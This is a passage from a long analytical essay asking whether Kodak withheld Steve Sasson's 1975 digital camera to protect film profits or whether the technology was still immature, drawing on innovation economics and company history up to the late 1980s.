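# Kodak's Shelved Digital Camera and Research That Threatens a Core Business

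## How Kodak earned its money, and why a firm might withhold its own invention

The Eastman Kodak Company of Rochester, New York, dominated amateur photography for more than a century. In 1975 Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built the first portable digital camera. Kodak did not sell it, and in January 2012 the company filed for bankruptcy. According to the popular account, Kodak failed because its managers buried the invention to protect film sales, since a digital camera uses no film, and let other companies take the market. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) write in *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* that the case has become a "canonical example" of a dominant firm failing when its industry changed technology.

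The motive is plausible, but companies also leave laboratory work unsold because it doesn't work well enough yet, it costs too much, or nobody can see how to make money from it. To judge how much of what Kodak did not sell over nearly four decades was withheld to protect film, we need to know how film made Kodak rich, and under what conditions a company in that position does better by withholding an invention than by selling it.

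### Cheap cameras and profitable film

In the 1870s a photographer's outfit cost around $50 (about $1,500 today), weighed 40 to 70 pounds and included a dark tent and corrosive chemicals. George Eastman, a bank clerk in Rochester, replaced the glass plates with rolls of film. The first Kodak camera went on sale in 1888 with enough film for 100 pictures. When the roll was finished, the owner mailed the whole camera to the company, which sent back paper prints and the camera, reloaded with film.

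The camera cost $25. Kodak had a $5 camera by 1895 and a $1 camera by 1900. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) quotes Eastman's reasoning, which helps explain these cuts. If cameras were the only source of profit, he saw no point in selling twice as many for the same net return. But each camera would use film until it wore out, and he expected the film to bring in at least as much as the camera had, and very likely more. He reckoned that any camera was "good for at least twenty spools" over its life. In this model, later called razor-and-blade after Gillette, a firm sells a device at a low margin and earns its money on consumables, the goods the device's owner must keep buying to use it.

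Film, along with the paper and chemicals used to turn it into prints, became Kodak's core business, the product line that earns most of a firm's profit. Competitors struggled to enter this market. Kodak introduced a colour film for amateurs in the 1930s and sold it for 80 years, and for 50 of those years nobody matched its quality.

Kodak could tolerate a rival's film camera because whoever bought it still needed film and might well buy Kodak's. A digital camera takes away both the film camera sale and the sale of the twenty spools, even if Kodak is the one selling it. Economists call it cannibalization when sales of a firm's new product replace sales of its own older one.

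Kodak had the means to develop a replacement for film. Eastman founded its research laboratories in 1912 with 20 people and a budget of $53,797, and his successors spent 5 to 6% of sales on research and development. The 1977 annual report called this the "research nickel", five cents of each dollar. Between 1966 and 2006 the spending came to $28.7 billion. In the 1980s Kodak accounted for 2% of all industrial research and development in the United States and employed more than 145,000 people. Its later trouble may have had more to do with the make-up of its research staff than with its research budget. Of the 1,669 people at the main Rochester laboratory in 1970, 548 were chemists, 115 were physicists and 28 were electrical engineers.

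### The replacement effect

The economic argument that a dominant firm has less to gain from a new technology goes back to Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow compared two possible inventors of a process that cuts the unit cost of a good from c to c′. One is a monopolist, whose profit would go from P to P′. The other is an outsider who would license the process to a competitive industry, in which firms sell at cost.

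Economists call an invention drastic if it cuts costs so much that even a monopolist using the new process would charge less than the old cost c. The old process can then no longer compete, so the outsider can set a royalty that captures the entire new monopoly profit, P′. The monopolist would also earn P′, but it was already earning P, so the invention is worth only P′ − P to it.

If the saving is smaller, the old process still keeps the price from rising above c. The outsider can charge a royalty of at most c − c′ per unit, which it collects on everything the competitive industry sells. The monopolist gains less than the same saving multiplied by its own output, which is lower because a monopolist restricts supply to keep the price up. So the monopolist has the weaker incentive here too. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature, calls this the replacement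 effect, a now common term taken from Jean Tirole, because the monopolist's new profit partly replaces profit it already had.

Arrow's result doesn't settle the Kodak case, though people often cite it as if it did. The monopolist in the model always gains something from the invention, since cheaper production can't lower its profit. The result therefore predicts that a monopolist will have little incentive to do research, but not that it will pay for the research, get a working device and then put it away. That would require the new product to earn less than the old sales it destroys. A camera without consumables easily might meet this condition, although Arrow's cost-saving process never does.

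Arrow was also considering a better way of making an existing good, whereas digital photography was a new good. Gilbert warns that Arrow's conclusion does not carry over directly. A monopolist with two products can sell the better one to people who will pay for it and the older one to everybody else, and may earn more from the pair than a newcomer could earn from the new product alone. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a theoretical paper, finds that the monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate, the reverse of Arrow's result. In its comparison of a monopolist selling both products with two rivals selling one each, this happens only if the new product is of higher quality than the old. Applying the theory to Kodak therefore requires knowing how digital pictures compared with film at the date in question.

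Finally, Arrow assumed that only the monopolist can invent. He wrote that a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can break into with their own innovations, should count as closer to competition. Kodak's position in film was very strong, but it could not stop an electronics company from making a camera.

### Preemption

Once a rival can bring out the invention, withholding it may not protect the incumbent's old profit, because the new product may reach the market anyway. Launching a product that hurts one's own sales because a rival would otherwise launch it is called preemption.

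In the standard model, which Gilbert and David Newbery published in 1982, an incumbent monopolist and a challenger both want the patent on a new technology. They assumed that whoever spends more on research is certain to get it, as in an auction. If the incumbent wins, it keeps its monopoly and earns M. If it loses, the two firms compete, with the incumbent earning I and the challenger C. The challenger will therefore pay up to C for the patent, and the incumbent up to M − I. Two competing firms normally earn less between them than a single monopolist would, so M − I is greater than C and the incumbent can outbid the challenger. The winner doesn't have to use the patent, so an incumbent could patent a technology before its rival does and never sell the product.

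As Gilbert's survey acknowledges, the result depends on several assumptions. The patent has to be the only way into the market. If there are several ways in, the incumbent must win all of them, while the challenger needs only one. The loser must also be unable to buy the patent rights afterwards. Salant (1982) challenged this assumption in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, arguing that if firms can sell those rights, an entrant that is better at research than the incumbent always wins the race.

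Jennifer Reinganum's objection, published in 1983, concerned certainty. In her model spending on research raises the chance of a discovery in any given month but never guarantees it. The incumbent collects its old profit until somebody succeeds, so every bit of research it does brings forward the end of that income. The challenger has no such income to lose. For a drastic invention Reinganum showed that the incumbent spends less than the challenger, which is Arrow's result again with a rival in the picture. (If the invention is drastic, the incumbent has no monopoly left to defend with the old technology, so the motive for outbidding the challenger disappears as well.)

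When an invention leaves the old technology some value, either the incumbent or the entrant may do more research. Gilbert reports that it is easy to construct plausible examples in which the incumbent does more than twice as much as the entrant. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) summarizes the exchange by saying that the preemptive effect is strongest when innovation is not drastic. Digital photography began as a poor substitute for film and later replaced it among amateurs, so neither model describes Kodak's situation over the whole period.

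### A worked example

Suppose a company makes a profit of 100 a year from film. A digital product would make 60 a year but reduce the film profit by 80. If the company launched it, total profit would be 80, made up of 20 from film and 60 from digital, which is 20 less than if it had done nothing. A newcomer with no film business would gain the full 60 from the same product. Managers who reject the product are therefore making the more profitable choice, as long as nobody else can launch it.

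Now suppose that if the company does not launch, a rival will with probability p, and that the rival's product would destroy the same 80 of film profit. Waiting is then worth 100 with probability 1 − p and 20 with probability p, for an expected value of 100 − 80p. Launching is still worth 80, so the company does better to launch if p is above 0.25, even though doing so damages its own film sales.

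If digital earns G and destroys D of film profit, launching pays when p, the chance of a rival, is greater than 1 − G/D. If D is 80, lowering G from 60 to 10 raises this threshold from 25% to 87.5%. A thin margin on digital cameras would thus make a company hold back even when it thinks a rival is likely.

This is a very simplified picture. It covers one year, treats all the profits as known, and leaves out the cost of development. It also assumes that the company cares only about expected profit, and that its decision has no effect on whether a rival tries. Two further assumptions affect the result more than they appear to.

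One assumption is that launching keeps the rival out. If the rival still enters with the same probability p, and competition cuts the company's digital profit from 60 to 25, launching is worth 80 − 35p and the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.44.

The other is that a company that waits loses its chance. Suppose instead that it can follow the rival into the market a little later and still earn the same 25. If the rival launches, the company gets 45 whether it went first or second. If the rival never launches, the company gets 100 by waiting and only 80 by launching, so waiting is never worse. Preemption therefore makes sense only if going first brings some advantage, such as patents, a brand, or manufacturing experience. A company that believes it can catch up whenever it needs to has no reason to hurry, and that belief may be reasonable even if it is wrong.

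### Three explanations for a product not sold

A firm might not sell something that works in the laboratory for at least three reasons. The popular explanation is revenue protection, in which the firm withholds or delays a usable product because it would reduce existing income. The second is technical immaturity, which means the product does not yet work well enough, or cheaply enough, for the people who would have to buy it. The third is that the product works and people want it, but nobody can sell it profitably. Vinokurova and Kapoor give the last two considerable weight. In their history, decades passed between the early technology and a mass market. By the time worldwide sales of digital cameras reached a million a year, in 1999, so many firms had entered that falling prices made it hard for any of them to stay profitable.

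We can separate these explanations by asking whether a firm with the same invention but no film business would have sold it. In the worked example it would have, for a gain of 60, so the incumbent's refusal can only be due to film. If that firm would also have lost money, film isn't needed to explain the refusal.

The revenue-protection explanation gains support if companies that didn't sell film were selling a comparable product at a profit while Kodak held back. Documents from the time in which managers give lost film sales as their reason would also support it, and they are better evidence than what people remember decades later, when the outcome is known. So would a pattern in Kodak's sales, such as selling digital equipment to customers who bought little film but not to those who bought a lot. If Kodak moved quickly once a rival appeared, with no technical advance in between to explain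 the change, that suggests its estimate of p had just gone up.

If the technology was immature, we would expect that nobody sold the product, or that those who tried found few buyers. The firm's own tests should show pictures much worse than film, or a price far above what amateurs paid, and the firm should have kept funding development in the meantime. Launches should follow improvements in sensors, storage and cost. If the problem was the lack of a profitable business model, we would expect to see firms later selling many cameras but earning little or nothing from them, including firms that never had a film business to protect.

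The test is limited because a rival's launch shows only that the rival expected a profit, not that a profit was possible. A newcomer also lacked Kodak's brand and drugstore distribution, so its failure would not prove that Kodak would have failed. The explanations can also be true together. "Digital earns less than film" may mean that digital loses money, in which case any company would decline it, or that it earns a respectable profit that is small compared with film's, in which case only a film company would decline it. Managers comparing margins don't have to specify which they mean.

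Kodak's copier business offers a partial test of whether poor returns alone kept the company out of digital cameras. In 1975, the year of Sasson's prototype, Kodak launched the Ektaprint, an office copier that had taken twelve years to develop and took no sales from film. The copier business lost about $30 million a year in its first five years, yet Kodak stayed in it until the 1990s. The company would therefore tolerate a long run of losses on a product that didn't threaten film, which is weak evidence against poor returns as the whole explanation. But Kodak had expected copiers to make money within a year or two, and it had reason to. Xerox had already shown how much offices would pay for copies, and by 1977 the American market for plain-paper copying was worth $2.9 billion a year. Nobody had yet shown similar demand for a camera without film.

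## The first digital camera and the decision not to sell it, 1972–1978

Kodak was working on electronic imaging well before it had a digital camera. For a spy satellite programme in 1956, its engineers designed a system to develop film in orbit, scan the negatives and radio the images to the ground. Vinokurova and Kapoor write that in 1972 the company assigned 22 researchers to develop an electronic image sensor. The team first produced a working one in 1979. A young engineer in a different laboratory built the 1975 camera without being asked to.

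Steve Sasson joined the research laboratory of Kodak's Apparatus Division in June 1973, at 23, with a master's degree in electrical engineering. In an interview with PetaPixel, *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, he says his supervisor offered him two projects. He could model exposure control for movie cameras, or see whether there was any use for the charge-coupled device (CCD), a new chip that Bell Labs had invented in 1969. Sasson chose the CCD and decided to build a camera around it.

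Sasson had no budget. According to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, he and a technician collected spare parts from Kodak's factory and laboratories and built the camera as a side project. Sasson gives much of the credit to three technicians, Jim Schueckler, Rick Osiecki and Bob DeYager, and remembers long hours in the laboratory with Schueckler. His supervisor, Gareth Lloyd, backed the idea and helped him present it inside the company.

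### How the prototype worked

The lens came from a bin of used parts on the Super 8 movie camera line, one floor below the laboratory. It projected the scene through an infrared-blocking filter onto a Fairchild CCD with 100 rows of 100 light-sensitive points. Each point supplied one pixel, so a picture had 10,000 pixels.

Light striking the silicon of a CCD frees electric charge, and voltages on a grid of electrodes trap the charge close to where it forms. After the exposure, the charge in each trap is proportional to the light that fell on it. The circuit then changes the voltages in sequence, which moves each packet of charge from trap to trap until it leaves the chip's output as a pulse.

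*Electronic Still Camera* (Lloyd and Sasson, 1978), the patent on the design, describes a 50-millisecond exposure in two halves. Half of the chip's points collected light for 25 milliseconds, and then the other half did the same while the first set of charges left the chip. Emptying the second set took another 25 milliseconds, so the whole picture was off the chip 75 milliseconds after the exposure began. The camera had no mechanical shutter. Once the power was on, the CCD produced one image after another, and pressing a second button let a single image through to the rest of the circuit.

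A converter, whose design Sasson took from a digital voltmeter, then turned each pulse into a four-bit number. Four bits allow 16 shades from black to white. At 10,000 pixels a picture came to 40,000 bits, and the camera held it temporarily in twelve memory chips of 4,096 bits each. Together these could store 49,152 bits, enough for one picture but not two. (Ten chips would have been enough on paper. But if each of a pixel's four bits went to a separate chip, which was a common layout, the chips had to come in fours, and eight of them could have held only 8,192 pixels.)

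The camera then copied the picture from its memory to a digital cassette. This took about 23 seconds, some 460 times as long as reading the picture off the chip, and the camera could not take another until the copying had finished. Sasson had wanted a camera with no moving parts, according to Science Chronicle's *Steven Sasson recalls Kodak’s journey to make world’s first digital camera* (2015), but a tape recorder has them. Tape was cheap, though, and Sasson told the radio station WTOP, in *Inventor of 1st digital camera*, that an ordinary audio cassette worked as well as the expensive digital kind.

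The temporary memory solved a problem with an earlier design. A British patent that Lloyd and Sasson cited had already proposed an electronic still camera, which sent the signal directly from the sensor to tape over about a second. Heat frees charge in silicon even in the dark, and in that time this "dark current" could build up enough to damage the picture. The damage would be uneven because the last points to leave the chip would have the longest time to gather unwanted charge. Lloyd and Sasson emptied the chip quickly and kept the picture in memory while the tape recorded it, so they needed neither a long wait on the sensor nor an expensive video recorder.

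To see the picture, the operator moved the cassette to a separate playback unit with its own microcomputer. Reading the tape took about as long as writing it had. The unit then interpolated the picture's 100 lines to 400 and generated a signal for an ordinary television set. The additional lines filled the screen but added no detail.

The camera weighed eight and a half pounds and ran on 16 batteries. In December 1975 Sasson carried it down the hall and photographed Joy Marshall, a technician working at a teletype machine. On the television her dark hair and the white background looked right, but her face was unrecognizable. "Needs work," she said, and left. Sasson had reversed the order of the four bits that encoded the brightness of each pixel. Black was 0000 and white was 1111, so neither changed, but a nearly black 0001 became 1000, a medium grey. It took about an hour to find the mistake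 and swap some wires.

Whether Sasson's camera was the first digital camera depends on the definition. *Amateur Photographer*, a British magazine, describes an earlier candidate, the Cyclops, which grew out of a do-it-yourself project in the February 1975 issue of *Popular Electronics*. Cromemco made it commercially as an accessory for the Altair 8800 computer. Its pictures had 32 by 32 pixels, about a tenth as many as Sasson's, and it had no storage of its own. Sasson's camera was the first to capture, digitize and store a picture in one portable device.

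### The demonstrations of 1976

Through 1976 Sasson showed the system to one group of Kodak managers after another. In *We Had No Idea*, which he wrote for a Kodak blog some thirty years later, he admits that "Film-less Photography" was a tactless title for a demonstration to that audience. In these demonstrations, he photographed the people in the room before explaining anything, then moved the tape to the playback unit and waited for their faces to appear on the television.

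He recalls that the managers asked why anyone would want to take pictures this way when there was nothing wrong with film, or look at them on a television set. They also asked how people would store the pictures and what an electronic photo album would look like, but not how the camera worked. Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute the decision not to sell the camera to doubt that customers wanted to see photographs on a screen, the low resolution, and the high cost.

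The objection to viewing photographs on television was stronger than it may sound now. A print showed finer detail and better colour than an American television signal could carry, so even an excellent sensor would have produced a worse picture than a drugstore print. Personal computers and home photo printers, which later gave people other ways to use digital pictures, barely existed or did not exist at all. Sasson fairly replied that Kodak already sold slide film to people who gathered to look at pictures on a wall, but he has since agreed that the managers were right about the resolution.

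They also distrusted the word "digital". The only digital product consumers were starting to use was the pocket calculator, so Sasson asked his audiences to imagine a calculator with a lens. In the technical report and the patent he called his invention an "electronic" camera, because "digital" made it seem even more distant and risky.

The managers most wanted to know when consumers could have such a camera. To answer them, Sasson picked the worst consumer film he could think of, the small 110 format for snapshot cameras, and asked Kodak's research laboratories how many pixels would equal it. They told him a million, or two million in colour. He then applied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and estimated that it would take 15 to 20 years.

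Vinokurova and Kapoor estimate that a frame of 35 mm film, the format used in more serious cameras, is equivalent to about 10 million pixels.

| Picture | Pixels | Multiple of the prototype | Years needed at one doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, black and white | 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 film, black and white | 1 million | 100 | 13 |
| 110 film, colour | 2 million | 200 | 15 |
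| 35 mm film | 10 million | 1,000 | 20 |

By Sasson's estimate, counting from 1976, a digital camera would match the cheapest film in about 1991 and 35 mm film in about 1996. He relied on Moore's law, which describes transistors, not image sensors or the price of a finished camera. Sasson says his estimate turned out well "for all the wrong reasons".

Evidence besides his memory supports the target of two million pixels. Vinokurova and Kapoor report that 80% of the film cameras in use in the 1980s had cost less than $50 and took pictures comparable to digital ones of more than two million pixels. Kodak customers with these cheap cameras were already getting the equivalent of 200 times as many points as the prototype could record, and in colour.

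### The technical report and the patent

Sasson described the system in a report of about forty pages, *A Hand-held Electronic Still Camera and its Playback System*. He wrote it in 1976, and Kodak circulated it internally in 1977, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Kodak Prototype (1975)*. In a long passage that Vinokurova and Kapoor reproduce, Sasson expected a small consumer camera that would take colour pictures in very low light, with a resolution at least comparable to 110 film. It would record sound with each picture and store the pictures in reusable memory that the owner could remove for playback. People would be able to send the pictures over ordinary communication channels.

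Sasson's forecast closely described the cameras that people eventually bought, but it was conditional. He called the prototype a first attempt that might "with improvements in technology" change how people took pictures. He also didn't expect film to vanish, and listed it with tape and video disk as a place where people would save their electronic pictures.

Lloyd and Sasson applied for the patent on 20 May 1977, and the US Patent Office granted it to Kodak on 26 December 1978. From then on, anyone could read how the camera worked, down to the timing of the pulses, so the popular story that Kodak hid the invention is not literally true. Kodak also earned money from its digital patents, but only much later.

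### Why Kodak did not sell it

There is evidence beyond the managers' word that the technology was immature. With a two-million-pixel sensor, each of Sasson's pictures would have taken up 8 million bits, at four bits per pixel. He would have needed nearly 2,000 of his memory chips, instead of twelve, to hold one picture, and about 77 minutes to write it to the cassette at the same speed. The camera therefore needed better memory and faster storage as well as a better sensor. Kodak's own sensor group had nothing that worked, and Sasson remembers the CCD he bought from Fairchild as highly temperamental.

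No company without a film business sold such a camera to photographers in these years either. Vinokurova and Kapoor date the first public demonstration of a prototype electronic still camera by any company to 1981. The Cyclops is a partial exception, since Cromemco had no film business to protect and released a camera much cruder than Sasson's. But the Cyclops was an accessory for people who already owned a computer, and it did not compete with snapshots. At most it suggests that Kodak could have sold a 10,000-pixel camera to a few hobbyists. That market would have been tiny for Kodak and would hardly have affected film sales.

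Snopes, a fact-checking website, similarly rates the story that Kodak hid the camera a "mixture" of truth and falsehood, largely because the device was not ready for the market. Amateur Photographer also partly attributes the managers' cool response to the poor pictures and the television, but suggests that the threat to film and processing may have mattered most. The managers understood that threat. Sasson had built the system to show that people could take pictures using no consumables except a little electricity.

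In the late 1970s Lloyd asked Douglass Harvey, the head of the Apparatus Division, whether Sasson should continue developing the prototype. "Yes, and I hope you will fail," Harvey replied. He let the work go on, but a manager at a company that didn't sell film would have had no reason to hope it failed.

Vinokurova and Kapoor quote this exchange in the 2022 draft of their history without citing a document for it. Lloyd had already died when Sasson wrote his blog account, so they probably had the story second-hand. They left it out of the passage on the camera in the 2025 published version. The exchange is still believable, and it fits their broader finding that managers paid for electronic research while worrying about its effect on film.

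The other famous remark comes from Sasson, in a New York Times interview that the Bend Bulletin ran as *At Kodak, some old things are new again* (2008). He said that because this was filmless photography, management's reaction was "that's cute — but don't tell anyone about it." He was summarizing, more than thirty years later, the responses of several people at several meetings, and he did not name a speaker. If someone did say it in 1976, it could also have been ordinary caution about patents, though Sasson gave film as the reason. In many countries, an inventor who shows an invention publicly before applying for a patent loses the right to one.

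Some of Sasson's strongest remarks about Kodak protecting film sales refer to later cameras. He has said that Kodak told him it could sell his camera but would not, because that would reduce film sales. Snopes quotes this as a remark about his early prototypes. Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975*, also drawing on the New York Times, links it to a far more advanced camera that Sasson built with Robert Hills in 1989. When he told WTOP that Kodak was "afraid of cannibalizing film", he was talking about a camera Kodak made for Apple in 1994. The technology was much better by then, so neither remark can settle what happened in 1976.

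The 2022 draft gives a doubtful date for a quotation from C.E.K. Mees, the founding director of Kodak's research laboratories. It has him commenting on Kodak's photocopier research "in the 1960s". In the quotation, he finds the work interesting but hates to see it done, because it would help others displace silver-halide photography, the chemistry on which film depends. But Clarke (1971), in *Charles Edward Kenneth Mees*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, records that Mees had retired by 1956 and died on 15 August 1960. If the words are his, he almost certainly said them earlier, perhaps in the 1950s, when Kodak was selling its first copiers. They would then show that the worry about helping film's competitors was older than digital photography, but they have no bearing on the decision about Sasson's camera.

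The surviving documents from the period, Sasson's report and the patent, are almost entirely about the technology. They confirm what the camera could do and that Sasson was already using 110 film as his standard. The evidence that managers worried about film comes mostly from recollections. This difference should not count for much, because engineers would not normally discuss their employer's possible loss of film sales in a technical report or patent. Minutes or budget papers from the managers' side would be more useful. Both explanations also rely on Sasson's memory. The 15-to-20-year estimate and the remark about keeping quiet both come from his later interviews, and he has had decades to learn how accurate the estimate was.

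The immaturity of the technology is enough to explain why Kodak had no digital camera for sale by 1978. Managers probably did fear losing film income, but they did not yet have a usable product to withhold. That fear could still have made them less willing to spend money on better sensors, storage and displays. Sasson based his estimate on the general progress of chips and did not consider how much a determined company could speed up development. In 1978, Kodak's forecasters did not expect digital technology to replace film until the 2000s, so managers had little reason to hurry even if they were not worried about film income.

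### What Kodak shelved

Kodak had one hand-built camera and one playback unit, which together demonstrated a way of taking pictures but were not a finished product. Sasson's team kept improving the playback unit during 1976, but left the camera unaltered and took the last picture with it around the end of that year. After the report circulated in 1977, nothing more came of the design for years, according to Digitalkameramuseum. Kodak declined to turn the prototype into a consumer camera or show it to the public, but the sensor group continued its work, and Sasson says he worked in digital photography until he retired in 2009.

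The prototype got little attention. Sasson was supposed to destroy it when the project ended, for tax reasons, because Kodak had paid for it out of its research budget. He thought it was too good to throw away, so he took it with him as he changed jobs within the company, and lost it for a time. "Nobody cared," he told PetaPixel. If Kodak had wanted to suppress the invention, it would presumably have kept closer track of the prototype.

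Kodak's silence about the camera is harder to explain. Sasson writes that, apart from the patent, Kodak disclosed nothing publicly about the work until 2001. According to the B&H Photography Podcast, many years passed before the company allowed him to speak about it. Protecting the patent application can explain the secrecy up to 1977, and perhaps until the patent was published at the end of 1978, but not for the two decades after that. Kodak may have thought that nobody would be interested in an old 10,000-pixel experiment. It may also have preferred that its film customers not hear about a Kodak camera that needed no film, which would have been a way to protect revenue by withholding publicity rather than a product.

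## Forecasts, Sony's challenge and Kodak's first electronic products, 1978–1989

In 1978, two years after Sasson's demonstrations, Kodak managers forecast that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s. Vinokurova and Kapoor mention the forecast in the 2022 draft of their history without saying who made it or how, and they leave it out of the 2025 published version. The forecast may have come from one of the models that former employees gave them of how fast people would adopt digital technology. If the draft has the date right, it was an excellent forecast, since digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002.

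It also fits Sasson's estimate that digital cameras would match film in the 1990s. Replacing film would take longer than matching it, because people would still have to buy the new cameras and find a way to view and keep the pictures.

Companies can easily put off preparing for a change more than twenty years away. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a million dollars of film profit lost in 2000 was worth about $123,000 in 1978. A million dollars earned from digital cameras in 2000 was worth the same, so a company with no film business would also have had reason to spend cautiously on them.

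### The Barabba study

On 24 August 1981, in Tokyo, Sony became the first company to publicly demonstrate a prototype electronic still camera. Around that time, one of Kodak's largest photofinishing retailers asked Vincent Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, whether to worry about digital photography. Barabba got the chief executive's support for a large study of the question. This account of the study comes from Global News Siliguri's *How Kodak Failed* (2018), a blog article by a colleague of Barabba's that draws on Barabba's book *The Decision Loom*.

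Barabba's researchers compared film and digital technology and estimated how quickly buyers would switch. They considered the cost of digital equipment, the quality of its images and prints, and whether cameras, displays and printers would work together. They concluded that digital photography could eventually replace film, but that few people would adopt it at first, so Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare. They also expected the arrival of a megapixel camera to be a tipping point, after which digital photography could be viable on its own.

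The article calls these projections remarkably accurate, and they were right about the 1980s. In July 1991, when the ten years were nearly up, CNN Money (1991) reported that the sensors in camcorders and electronic cameras still recorded only about 300,000 pixels, barely more than Sony's prototype. But worldwide sales of digital cameras did not reach a million until 1999, and film sales did not start to fall until 2001. Ten years was therefore a good estimate of how long Kodak was safe, but if Barabba meant that digital cameras would begin to displace film in about 1991, he was too early by most of a decade. The megapixel milestone was a poor guide to timing, since Kodak built a megapixel sensor in 1986, long before ordinary customers could afford one.

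Barabba gave his account when Kodak was close to bankruptcy and the outcome was known, but a magazine article from the early 1980s gives it some support. Moore (1983) wrote in *Embattled Kodak enters the electronic age*, published in *Fortune*, that a competitive electronic still camera was "at least a decade away". Moore gave no source for this estimate, and it may well have come from Kodak, which had recently set up a marketing intelligence group. Either way, people were using a ten-year horizon at the time, so Barabba did not invent it afterwards.

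Kodak's spending makes it hard to accept the blog article's further claim that the company did little with its ten years. From the early 1980s, according to Vinokurova and Kapoor, Kodak gave a third of its research budget to digital technologies. Moore reported that electronics would get three-quarters of the money for new research projects in 1984, and that Kodak was adding ten electrical engineers for each new chemical engineer. In 1992 a securities analyst, Ty Govatos, thought the company was spending too much on replacing film. He complained of a "10-year panic in electronic photography" that was costing Kodak $200 to $400 million a year in operating losses.

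The article is more reliable when it says that Kodak used digital technology to support film. What Kodak built with the money matters more here than how much it spent.

### Two companies with no film to protect

Sony called its prototype the Mavica, short for magnetic video camera. It had 279,300 pixels, about 28 times as many as Sasson's camera, and stored up to 50 pictures on a two-inch floppy disk. To see them, the owner put the disk in a separate viewer connected to a television or monitor.

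The Mavica was an analog camera, not a digital one. It recorded a picture as a continuously varying signal, like a videotape, instead of as numbers. Larish's *Electronic Imaging In Consumer Photography* describes Sony and Canon as early sellers of these "analog still video systems". The difference mattered little to Kodak's film business, since neither analog nor digital cameras needed film.

Sony estimated that the camera would cost about $660, the viewer $220 and each disk $2.60. Kodak thought this unrealistic. According to Moore, it expected the expensive sensor to push the price above $1,000, too much for a mass market. The pictures looked acceptable on a television but fuzzy in print. John Robertson, who managed Kodak's consumer and professional markets, told a photography magazine in 1981 that electronic cameras did not meet amateurs' needs, for reasons including cost, convenience,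 quality and size. A Kodak manager would probably have said this publicly whether or not he believed it. But even Kodak had underestimated the price. Sony finally launched the Mavica in the United States in 1987 with a 380,000-pixel sensor, at $4,000, six times its original estimate.

Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute the six-year delay to poor image quality, high cost, and the time spent trying to make the floppy disk an industry standard. Sony also changed its intended customers during those years. It had planned to sell the camera to consumers, but by the summer of 1983, when the Mavica was due in American shops, Japanese newspapers were trying out a black-and-white version and Sony had nothing to say about the colour one.

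Canon reached the market first, in July 1986, with the RC-701. The camera cost $2,595 and had 380,000 pixels. A viewer cost another $2,695, a colour printer $6,500, and a device for sending pictures over telephone lines $19,900, for a total of $31,690. *Popular Photography* compared the prints to photographs on low-quality newsprint, a less serious criticism given that newspapers were among the intended customers. A photographer who could send a picture by telephone no longer had to develop the film, make a print and get it to the office before the deadline.

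Unlike Kodak, Sony sold no film, so it lost nothing when a customer stopped using film. It wanted the consumer market and had announced a product and a price, but still could not deliver. When Sony and Canon started selling electronic cameras, amateurs didn't buy them, and according to Larish only a few commercial and professional users took an interest. Film revenue is therefore not needed to explain why no company sold an electronic snapshot camera to American amateurs in the early 1980s.

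Kodak's own customers also gave it reasons to take picture quality seriously. In 1982 it launched the disc camera, which was small and very easy to use, but its negatives measured only 8 by 10 millimetres. Kodak shipped eight million in the first year, but dealers still had more than a million after Christmas. Buyers found the prints grainier than expected, and the editor of *American Photographer* told Moore that after four or five rolls the poor quality outweighed the convenience. The evidence is mixed, since Kodak's surveys found that 90% of American owners were satisfied, and the company sold 25 million disc cameras in six years. Still, even a disc negative almost certainly recorded far more detail than the Mavica's sensor, and the disc camera cost about $68.

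The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of immature technology. Canon is only a partial control because, although it had no film profits to lose, an electronic camera could take sales from its film cameras. Kodak also had better sensors than Sony or Canon. By late 1982 it had one with 50% more capacity than the Mavica's, and by 1986 one with nearly four times as many pixels as Canon's camera. Sony's failure to make a good enough camera therefore doesn't prove that Kodak would have failed too.

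Another difficulty is that Sony's decisions depended partly on Kodak's. In October 1982 Kodak showed its electronic imaging equipment at Photokina, the photographic trade fair in Cologne, although it normally revealed nothing until a product was ready to sell. Research director Leo Thomas made a point of personally demonstrating the equipment to his counterparts at Sony. In their 2022 draft, Vinokurova and Kapoor suggest that this display of strength "arguably" kept other manufacturers out of the market until 1986.

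If they are right, Kodak had found an alternative to launching or waiting, the options in the worked example. It was trying to lower p, the chance of a rival launch, by convincing Sony that it would face a stronger competitor. But the demonstration probably had little effect. Sony already had problems with cost and picture quality that Kodak had not caused, Canon went ahead anyway, and the 2025 version of the history explains the delay without mentioning deterrence.

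### What Kodak built

Kodak had worked on electronic cameras before either Sony's prototype or Sasson's. Gerald Zornow, Kodak's chairman from 1972 to 1976, told Moore that in the early 1970s the company developed a video system with both a movie camera and a still camera. He called it "a hell of a good product" with excellent pictures on a television screen, but said, "We killed it off, though, when we found out what the costs were." Zornow was recalling events a decade old and had no particular reason to volunteer a fear of losing film sales. But he had retired by then, and he gave cost as the reason, as Kodak did with Sasson's camera.

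Kodak's sensor group, which had produced its first working device in 1979, saw it go into a product in 1981.

| Year | Product | Price | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | SP-2000, a motion camera that captured more than 2,000 images a second | $110,000 | Engineers studying fast-moving machinery |
| 1982 | Viewer that showed film negatives on a television | Prototype, not for sale | Amateurs who took pictures on film |
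| 1986–1987 | Videk Megaplus, a stationary black-and-white camera with 1.4 megapixels | $11,500 to $18,000 | Factories and scientific laboratories |
| 1987 | Portable megapixel camera | Prototype, not for sale | The military |
| 1987 | Still-video recorders, a stand for converting prints and slides, and a picture transmitter | Similar to Canon's and Sony's | News organizations and other businesses |

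The 1.4-megapixel sensor of 1986 was the first in the world with more than a million pixels. A consultant at Arthur D. Little told the *New York Times* that it had surprised the industry, since most people had expected such an advance to come from Japan. Kodak's engineers chose the number of pixels partly to make photographic-quality five-by-seven-inch prints. But Wilbur Prezzano, who ran the photographic products group, pointed out that a frame of 35 mm film held 15 times as much information.

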